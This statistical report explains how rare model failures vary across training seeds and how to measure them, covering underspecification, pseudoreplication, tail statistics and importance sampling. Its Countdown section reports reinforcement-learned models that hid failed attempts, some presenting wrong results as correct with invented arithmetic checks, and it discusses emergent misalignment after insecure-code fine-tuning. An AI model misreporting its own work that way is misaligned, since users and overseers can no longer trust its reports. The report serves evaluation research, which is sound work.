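# Rare failures across training seeds: estimating their rate and detecting the effect of a safety intervention

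## What is a tail failure rate across training seeds, and why can one trained model not reveal it?

Training a neural network is a random process. Running the same training procedure twice, with the same data and settings, produces two different models, which sometimes differ in how safely they behave. The tail failure rate across training seeds describes the worst models that one procedure can produce: how often they fail, and what share of all possible models they make up. "Tail" means the extreme end of a distribution. Here the distribution is over trained models, so a single model is only one point in it.

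### Recipes, seeds and runs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed rule that uses them to turn text into more text. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples from a shuffled data set. Developers then usually train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, specialised data set. In reinforcement learning, they score answers the model produces and make the high-scoring ones more likely. The starting weights, the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples all depend on chance. A pseudorandom number generator makes these random choices, and the *seed* is the number that starts it.

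The *recipe* is everything that stays fixed between repeats: the data, the network architecture, the objective, and the hyperparameters (settings such as step size). A *run* is one execution of the recipe and yields one trained model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) counts the seed as part of the recipe. This report instead follows *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), which leaves the seed out, so that a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) is one sample from a recipe. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the recipe intended to make the trained model safer, such as adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. An experiment has two *arms*, the runs with the intervention and the runs without it.

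Training can produce different models even when the seed is fixed. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning with the same seed and data order, changing only how the software split each batch for computation. The split would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but on real hardware it changes the rounding, and the resulting models differed widely in how often they admitted that an attempt had failed. Publishing a seed therefore does little to help someone reproduce the model on other machines.

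### The distribution of failure rates

Let $p_i$ be the failure rate of run $i$, meaning the probability that the model from that run fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the prompts that ordinary users send. Each model's failure rate is a fixed number that testing can only estimate. The rate varies across runs with distribution $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that a new run has a failure rate of at most $x$.

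An investigator might want to know several properties of $F$. One is its mean, the failure rate averaged over all possible runs. Another is a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is the smallest $x$ for which $F(x)$ reaches 0.99. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2026) applies this definition to repeated training runs. A third property is the share of bad runs, $\beta(t) = P(p_i > t)$, where the investigator sets the threshold $t$ in advance. Choi and colleagues define the same quantity for performance scores, as the probability that a run falls below a required score, and add a tolerance, the largest such probability that a user accepts. They point out that the required score and the tolerance are both value choices that somebody makes on behalf of the people the model serves, and that reporting the mean leaves these choices unstated. The mean can also mislead,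 since a recipe with a better average may have a larger share of failed runs.

### Rare inputs and rare runs

A failure can be rare because every training run fails on a few inputs, or because a few runs fail on many inputs. For example, suppose every run of one training recipe, A, fails on 0.1% of prompts. With another recipe, B, 99 runs in 100 never fail and the remaining one fails on 10% of prompts.

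| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate over runs | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | about 1 percentage point |
| 99th percentile of the failure rate | 0.1% | 0% |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of runs that fail on more than 1% of prompts | 0% | 1% |
| Failures if one model answers a million prompts | about 1,000 | none, or about 100,000 |

The means agree because 1% of 10% is 0.1%, but almost all the other statistics differ. The 99th percentile of B is zero, since exactly 99% of runs are clean, but any higher quantile is 10%. A single quantile can therefore mislead when the bad runs form a separate cluster. The last row matters for harm because all copies of a deployed model share one set of weights. If those weights come from a bad run of B, every copy has the 10% failure rate.

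Someone who trains five models with recipe B has a 95% chance ($0.99^5$) of getting no bad ones. All five then look perfect, and B seems better than A, because testing any model from A on a few thousand prompts reveals its 0.1% failure rate.

Real recipes show both patterns. Choi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large many times to detect hallucinated answers, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the bar, and several of those were close to guessing. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. This resembles recipe B, except that bad runs are more common. The other pattern, rare failures within one model, appears in a comment on the post *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, which concerns models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The commenter had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter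 model, got one strikingly harmful answer, and then drew 1,000 more answers to the same prompt without seeing another as bad. But this was one run, and according to the post, identically fine-tuned models differ from seed to seed. A low failure rate in one model could therefore come from a recipe like A or from one whose next run fails far more often.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this phenomenon underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Developers can't use the score to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

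Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their training seed had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the same images. Two models for diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs were similarly calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type absent from that data.

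D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural failure, where the training data reward the wrong behaviour and identically trained models should all show the same defect. This roughly matches the contrast between A and B, though underspecification implies only that runs differ, not that a few are terrible. Feng and colleagues connect underspecification to safety. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but did not specify whether a model should admit to a wrong one. Across 20 runs, the rate of admitting wrong answers ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, while the share of solved problems stayed between 0.340 and 0.490. They also tested the explanation with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the phrase belonged in the answer, its final frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. When a marker in the prompt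 did determine this, all 20 runs followed the rule halfway through training and 19 still did at the end.

### What counts as one observation

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the mean of $n$ independent observations with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a mean of many observations, it extends about two standard errors to either side. Both depend on what the investigator counts as $n$. The *unit of replication* is what must be repeated independently to increase $n$, and for a question about a recipe it is the run.

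Suppose a tester puts a million prompts to one model from recipe B and treats them as a million observations of the recipe. Ninety-nine times in a hundred there are no failures, and the 95% upper limit comes out at about three failures per million prompts, over 300 times below the recipe's true mean. The hundredth time the estimate is 10%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, and is a hundred times too high. The interval never contains the right answer. With $n$ runs and $m$ fresh prompts for each, the squared standard error of the recipe's mean is

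$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-run variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance from prompt to prompt within a run. For one run of B and a million prompts, the first term is about one in ten thousand and the second about one in a billion. More prompts shrink only the second.

Stuart Hurlbert defined this error in 1984 and called it pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a million data packets from one simulation as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Similarly, a researcher cannot learn whether male mice have heavier brains than females by weighing one brain of each sex five times (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018, *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*). In an example from *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*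 (Reynolds, 2026), four mice in one cage receive one drug and four in another cage receive a second. The sample size is two, not eight, because the experimenter assigned the drugs to cages. The error is common in biology, even where regulators give clear guidance. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%.

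Language models offer more ways to mistake related measurements for independent ones, since a tester can draw many answers to each prompt, give many prompts to each model and save many checkpoints of each training run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that counting every answer as independent would have inflated one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold, and that figure accounts only for repeated answers to the same prompt. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows good practice by naming the training run as its unit of replication and treating checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run.

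A small sample can be uninformative even when the unit is right. Five runs of B usually give five zeros, so the standard deviation is zero and the confidence interval has no width and is centered on the wrong value. Comparisons have the same problem. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose an intervention completely eliminates the bad runs of B, and an experiment has five runs in each arm. In 95% of such experiments, neither arm has a bad run, so there is no difference to detect. In most of the rest, one of the ten runs is bad, and it would fall in the untreated arm half the time even if the intervention had no effect. The power is therefore close to zero even for a perfect intervention, and raising it enough would take far more runs than most experiments have.

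### A claim about a model and a claim about a recipe

A developer might object that the failure rate across seeds doesn't matter in practice, because users interact only with the deployed model. On this view, the developer should test that model and can ignore the other training runs.

The objection is strong for recipe B. Fifty random prompts expose a bad run with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, about 99.5%, so a developer who tests before release and discards runs that fail can manage without knowing $F$. A practitioners' handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), also defends using a single seed for measurements that average over many prompts, but not for a two-point gain from reinforcement learning or for any claim that a method is stable. However, its general principle that a small spread inside one trial can show that the variance between seeds must be small is too broad. Recipe B is a counterexample,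 because a clean run has no spread across prompts even though one run in a hundred fails.

The objection is right that a claim about a model needs evidence about that model only, but a claim about a recipe is a different claim. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguished the "model" from the "learning approach", and Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished the "artifact" from the "procedure". Reimers and Gurevych also showed how comparing single models can mislead people about learning approaches. They trained 100,000 networks with identical code on each of seven language tasks, split them into two groups, and compared single networks across the groups. A significance test at the 5% level found a difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. The test was sound, since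 the two networks in each of those pairs did differ. But it would be wrong to conclude that one approach was better, because both groups used the same one.

Claims about a training recipe matter most when someone will run the recipe again. Fine-tuning services train a new model for each customer, and organisations retrain as their data change. Choi and colleagues observe that if one run in five fails, one customer in five gets a failed model, and a customer who supplied only training data may have no way to notice. Customers can't rely on documentation to tell them the failure rate. Choi and colleagues surveyed the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models, and none included a figure for how often training fails, while three included results from more than one run.

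When a developer changes the recipe for the next model in a series, that model is also a new training run, so its results may differ partly by chance. The last recipe for *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a small Turkish language model, was trained with three seeds. Their helpfulness scores ran from 75.2 to 81.2, nearly the whole range of the previous fourteen checkpoints across all recipes. The report concludes that two seeds are too few to distinguish the effect of a recipe from chance. The prompts on which a model fails can also change between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety benchmarks test one checkpoint and credit the result to its data and safety training, yet a second pretraining run of the same recipe failed on partly different prompts.

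A published claim that a safety method works is a claim about recipes, because readers will apply the method to their own models. König and colleagues define the causal effect of a change $a$ as $E[y(a)] - E[y(\emptyset)]$, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Because the recipe does not fix the seed, each expectation is an average over runs, and one run per arm estimates it poorly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of the same small model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, so an experimenter with one run per arm could report an improvement of 0.09 from an intervention that does nothing. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an effect of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under three seeds, each statistically significant within its own run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026)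 found the same problem in a 35-billion-parameter model, where seeds produced more variance than any change it tested to the data or recipe.

Even a precise estimate of that average effect would not show whether the intervention made bad runs rarer. An intervention on recipe B could cut the share of bad runs from 1% to 0.5%, or it could leave that share unchanged and cut the failure rate of each bad run from 10% to 5%. Both changes halve the mean failure rate, but only the first makes bad runs rarer, because a run with a 5% failure rate is still above the 1% threshold for a bad run.

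In the last case, the developer tests the deployed model itself, but the tests may not reach the failure, as when a clinic buys a camera that the test set did not include. A failure can also look like success. Choi and colleagues point out that a collapsed hallucination detector, which flags nothing, looks just like one that has found no hallucinations. If bad runs of B fail only in ways the tests miss, a clean test result is no evidence that the deployed model is a good one, and the probability that it is bad stays at the recipe's 1%. To learn that figure, the developer has to examine other runs of the recipe under conditions that reveal the failure.

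## How much does unsafe behaviour vary between runs of the same recipe?

Runs of the same recipe tend to score similarly on the task that training rewards, but they can differ greatly in behaviour that the reward does not measure. The most detailed evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' experiments on admitting failure.

### Admitting failure

In their main task, Countdown, a model is given four numbers and must combine them all by arithmetic to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 865 correct solutions and 135 unsuccessful searches that end with an admission of failure. They then trained it with 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. All 20 runs started from the same fine-tuned model but differed in the order of the problems and in the answers the model happened to sample.

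Each run's admission rate is the share of its wrong answers that admitted the failure, measured on 480 answers to 20 fixed problems. Across runs, this rate had a standard deviation of 0.185, about four times that of the share of problems solved (0.047). It ranged from 0.257 in the worst run to 0.903 in the best. Some of the unacknowledged failures ended on a wrong result without comment, while others presented the result as correct, sometimes with an invented check of the arithmetic. These false claims made up between 9% and 28% of failed attempts, depending on the run.

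The mean admission rate does not show this variation. It changed little, from 0.677 before reinforcement learning to 0.628 after it, with ten runs above the starting value and ten below. Across runs, the solve rate had almost no correlation with the admission rate (−0.03), so a developer could not find the bad runs by looking for low solve rates.

The size of the spread depends on how it is measured. Admissions were counted by searching for fixed phrases, and broader definitions lowered the standard deviation to 0.163 or, at the broadest, 0.113. The 20 test problems were selected as ones on which the starting model had failed and admitted it. On the other 80 problems in the test set, the rates still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88.

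The pattern recurred in other models and on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid:

| Model and task | Runs | Admission rate | Standard deviation | Solve rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.185 | 0.340–0.490 | 0.047 |
| OLMo-2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.255 | 0.375–0.492 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.349 | 0.460–0.610 | 0.044 |
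| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.281 | 0.150–0.561 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.238 | 0.302–0.619 | 0.106 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.047 | 0.227–0.263 | 0.013 |

The two larger models also varied considerably in how many problems they solved, so the contrast between skill and honesty is less clear for them. The spread does not require fine-tuning on failure reports, since it also appeared in the 32B runs, which were only asked in the prompt to report failures. The runs in the last row used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and had a much smaller spread. They also solved fewer problems, so the algorithm may not be the reason.

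Four other models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4 and a distilled version of Qwen, did not show the same large spread. Each had only three runs, which is weak evidence, because three draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.185 fall within 0.2 of one another about 27% of the time. Four such results would still be surprising, so the spread probably depends on the model.

The variation between runs also depends on when training stops. In the main experiment, the standard deviation grew from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.185 at step 300. When Feng and colleagues trained three of the 1.5B runs for 600 steps, all three almost stopped admitting failure by the original definition, while five 7B runs ranged from 0 to 0.918 at the same step. The figures in the table are therefore specific to the length of training.

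### Rounding errors and restarts

Changing the seed changes many things at once, so Feng and colleagues also varied single sources of randomness. The first was rounding, which depends on how the software splits a batch for computation. With the seed fixed, six ways of splitting the 32 sampled answers in each training step gave admission rates of 0.186, 0.519, 0.836, 0.787, 0.848 and 0.644, a standard deviation of about 0.25. That is at least as large as the spread from changing the seed, although six runs give only a rough estimate. The solve rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463.

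Five repeats of one configuration reproduced the original run exactly, so these differences came from rounding and not from another uncontrolled factor. Switching to a different type of GPU changed the admission rate from 0.787 to 0.204, so a developer can't make a list of seeds to avoid.

The other test checked whether runs still diverge late in training. It continued one run ten times from its complete saved state at step 150, including the random number generators, and changed only the randomness of later answers. By step 300, the ten continuations had admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, half of which tracked a meaningless codeword instead of admissions. Across the eight tests, the standard deviation among continuations ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. The median was 0.10, so the later randomness alone typically produced about half the standard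 deviation of the 20 full retrainings.

A good result halfway through training is therefore a poor predictor of the final result. In the main experiment, the rankings of runs at steps 150 and 300 had a correlation of only 0.14. None of these experiments repeated pretraining, the long first stage on general text, which could add further variation. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on refusals had never compared separate runs of one data recipe.

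### Weakly constrained behaviour

Feng and colleagues attribute the spread in admission rates to the reward, which does nothing to correct the rate when it drifts. Their control with the phrase "Thanks for the question", which has nothing to do with failure, supports this. They put the phrase into half of the fine-tuning examples, whether or not the attempt in the example succeeded, and the starting model used it in 49% of answers. After reinforcement learning, its frequency varied widely across runs, except when a marker in the prompt determined where the phrase belonged.

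The reward did not depend on the phrase in either version, so the lack of a reward for a behaviour is not enough to make it unstable. The versions differed in how firmly the earlier fine-tuning had tied the phrase to something in the prompt. Consistent with this explanation, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed answers cut the standard deviation of the admission rate by about half.

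But the account does not predict how large a spread will be. In a further set of controls, fine-tuning taught models to end failed attempts with a fixed sentence. The standard deviation across 20 runs was 0.088 for a sentence about a copper kettle, 0.172 for "Roses are red, violets are blue", and 0.141 and 0.229 for two wordings of a real admission. The largest spread is more than twice the smallest, even though the training constrained all four sentences in the same way. A developer therefore still has to measure how much a particular behaviour varies across runs.

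### What image classifiers showed

Some of the variation in measured failure rates between runs is evaluation noise, the error from testing each run on a finite number of prompts. This noise can make models with the same true failure rate look different. Earlier work on image classifiers found that it can account for nearly all of the apparent spread.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, to look for seeds with radically different results. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard counted the extremes as "black swans" because computer vision researchers often treat a gain of that size as significant. However, 10,000 draws from a bell curve with this standard deviation typically span about 1.8 points, as they did here,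 so the best and worst seeds look like the ends of an ordinary distribution rather than a separate group.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) examined whether runs that score higher on a test set are better models in general. Jordan trained 60,000 classifiers with one recipe on the same data set and split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the other, so most of their advantage was specific to the images in the first half.

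The same study gives a formula for separating real variation from noise. Let $V$ be the variance across runs of the measured error rate on $n$ images, and let $v_i$ be the variance across runs of the error on image $i$, where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If all runs are equally good overall and make their errors independently from image to image, $V$ should equal $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i$. Any excess comes from runs that are better or worse across the board, and an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true error rate is

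$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right).$$

The measured standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.149 percentage points, and 0.145 would be expected if errors were independent. The estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was 0.033 points, so only about a twentieth of the measured variance came from real differences between runs.

Chance can explain the variation between Countdown runs in solve rate, but little of the variation in admissions. On a test of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the solve rate was 0.045, exactly what chance would produce if all 20 runs were equally good. The rewarded skill therefore varies like the accuracy of the image classifiers. For admissions, each run had somewhat under 300 failed answers to score, which implies noise of about 0.03. Removing this noise lowers the standard deviation only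 from 0.185 to about 0.18.

The classifier results therefore do not establish how much behaviour varies between runs when training does not reward it. Picard and Jordan both measured accuracy, which their training procedures optimised, and their main tests used images of the same kind as the training data. Jordan found more variation when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large, an older language model, the true standard deviation on a paraphrase task was 2.08 points, ten times that of a smaller version of the model. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Safety tests often combine both conditions, since they give a fine-tuned model requests unlike those it was fine-tuned on.

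### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Evaluation noise matters more for experiments with fewer runs or smaller differences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction data sets, with five seeds for each combination of model and data set. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every combination, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

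The size of the effect is less certain. The widest gap between seeds was from 0.73 to 0.82. With 440 requests and a true rate near 0.78, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.02. With that much noise, the highest and lowest of five equally harmful models would differ by 0.09 or more about 1% of the time. But this gap was the widest of 40 comparisons (four combinations of model and data, five training lengths and two sampling settings), so it is not strong evidence on its own that the true rates differ. Results also varied enough across five repeats of the test on a single model to change a researcher's conclusion.

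In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for all but one model. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The effect is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code. The table lists the models with a significant effect ($p < 0.05$) on at least one seed. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference in scores at least this large if the type of code had no effect.

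| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 ($p$ < 0.001) | +4.42 ($p$ < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 ($p$ < 0.001) | +1.21 ($p$ < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 ($p$ = 0.051) | +2.06 ($p$ < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 ($p$ = 0.205) | +2.29 ($p$ = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 ($p$ = 0.192) | +1.00 ($p$ < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 ($p$ = 0.057) | −0.37 ($p$ = 0.038) |

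Schreiber and Goldstein class the first two models as consistently misaligned and the next three as inconsistent, because those three pass the test on only one seed. A researcher who trained only one seed could have reached either conclusion about each of the three, depending on which seed it was. This doesn't show that the seed determined whether these models became misaligned, because an effect can be significant on one seed and not on the other even when the two effects don't differ significantly from each other.

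The $p$-values can be used to check this because they imply a standard error for each effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two seeds differ by 0.95 with a standard error of about 1.4, well within evaluation noise. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the differences are about 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, assuming both seeds were measured equally precisely. Both are below the roughly 2 needed for significance. The clearest sign of a seed effect is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the study classes as not misaligned. Its effect changes sign between seeds, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. Even that is not conclusive, because among 11 models with two seeds, chance alone would produce at least one difference this large about 5% of the time.

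### Humps, long tails and clusters

The share of bad runs depends on the shape of the distribution, which the standard deviation does not measure. Researchers have found several shapes. Picard's accuracies form a single narrow peak, and the worst of 10,000 runs is only about one percentage point below the mean.

Other distributions are skewed, with most runs close together and a few far out on one side. In the main Countdown experiment, the share of failed attempts that ended silently on a wrong answer averaged 14% across the 20 runs but ranged from 0% to 51%. In one control, 13 of 20 runs kept a polite closing sentence in every solved answer, while the lowest run kept it in 79.6%.

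Results across seeds can also form two clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and found that near the transition some seeds acquire the ability and others do not. In one experiment they reset the last layers of a Qwen model with half a billion weights to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the guessing level. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or better.

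All-or-nothing scoring can create clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at the loss, a continuous measure that rises as the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. The clusters remained, and the researchers confirmed them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak ($p$ < 0.001). But the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds. As with Countdown, the quantity that training optimised did not reveal the differences elsewhere.

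Their grammar experiment shows how clusters can arise from underspecification. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one. They then tested which rule each model had learned, using new sentences on which the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models, which were too small to learn either rule properly, had scores in a single cluster around 70%.

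These are capabilities rather than safety failures, but the hallucination detectors that Choi and colleagues trained also fell into a good cluster and a bad one. The admission rates may do the same, but 20 runs are rarely enough to distinguish two overlapping clusters from a single broad one.

With two clusters, the standard deviation becomes actively misleading. Suppose a share $q$ of runs has failure rate $b$ and the rest have a lower rate $a$. The standard deviation across runs is then

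$$(b-a)\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

which combines how bad the bad runs are with how common they are. A few terrible runs can give the same value as many slightly worse ones. The four invented distributions below all have a mean failure rate of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.09:

| Distribution of failure rates | Share of runs above 0.5 | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Half the runs at 0.21, half at 0.39 | 0% | 0.39 |
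| Bell curve | 1.3% | 0.51 |
| Exponential tail starting at 0.21 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 90% of runs at 0.27, 10% at 0.57 | 10% | 0.57 |

Assuming a bell curve would underestimate the share of bad runs in the last row almost eightfold. The formula also gives the same standard deviation when 10% of runs are bad as when 90% are, and it gives zero when all of them are. An intervention that reduces the standard deviation therefore doesn't necessarily make the recipe safer.

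When runs fall into clusters, it is more informative to report the share of runs in each cluster and the typical result within it. Zhao and colleagues did this for models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but around that size the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually.

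## How is the rate of a rare failure measured in a single trained model?

To compare runs, an investigator must first measure each run's failure rate. The Countdown models failed so often that a few hundred answers were enough. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of that size will almost certainly find no failures, so researchers have looked for ways to make rare failures more common during testing or to predict them from near misses.

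### Direct sampling

The simplest method is to draw $m$ prompts at random, let the model answer each one once, and count the failures. If the prompts are independent and the model's failure rate is $p$, the number of failures $X$ has a binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \binom{m}{x} p^x (1-p)^{m-x}.$$

The natural estimate of $p$ is $X/m$, with standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For a rare failure, the standard error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$, so precision depends on the expected number of failures, $mp$. The standard error is about 32% of $p$ with ten expected failures and 10% with a hundred. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million answers.

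The standard error is useless when the test finds no failures, because its estimated value is then zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the usual confidence intervals shrink to the single point zero in this case. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids the problem by working directly with the binomial distribution. For $x$ observed failures, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

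$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

Ten failures in 10,000 answers, for example, give an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. With no failures in $m$ answers, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/m}$, or about $3.7/m$.

Since a clean test leaves only the upper limit in question, testers often put the whole 5% error probability on that side. The limit is then the failure rate at which a clean test has a 5% chance of occurring. Solving $(1-p)^m = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/m$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This approximation is called the *rule of three* and comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 and notes that regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. At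 30, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

### Why 10,000 prompts cannot find a one-in-a-million failure

If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts is too small to measure the rate accurately. The test has a 99% chance of finding no failures, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03%, 300 times the true rate. If the test finds a failure, it almost always finds just one, which gives an estimated rate of 0.01%, 100 times the true rate.

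| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 10,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Prompts for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million | 100 million |

The last two rows also show that a clean test does little to distinguish a safe model from a safer one. The models' failure rates differ tenfold, but one passes 90% of the time and the other 99%. Kaur (2026) makes similar comparisons in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur checked eight test suites and found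 them large enough for common kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

Running more prompts does not remove scoring errors. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, and another model judging its answers wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a test of three million prompts would produce about 300 false alarms and three real failures. Someone would have to check every flagged answer. Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct because nobody checks the unflagged answers.

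### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures common during testing and then corrects for having done so. Let $y$ be anything that can happen in a test, such as a particular answer, let $P(y)$ be its probability in normal use, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws from a different distribution $Q$, called the *proposal*, under which failures are frequent. The failure rate is

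$$p = \sum_y P(y) f(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y).$$

The second form is an average under $Q$, so the tester can estimate it from $k$ draws $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the proposal:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f(y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is small when the proposal $Q$ makes an outcome much more likely than it normally is. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

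Consider a prompt to which a model can give two kinds of harmful answer, A and B:

| Answer | Probability in the model, $P$ | Probability in the proposal, $Q$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9990 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| Harmful, kind A | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

The true failure rate is 0.001. Suppose 100 draws from the proposal contain 28 answers of kind A and 23 of kind B. The estimate is $(28 \times 0.0030 + 23 \times 0.0005)/100 = 0.00096$. Its standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 57,000 answers to reach the same precision, and 100 direct samples would probably contain no failures.

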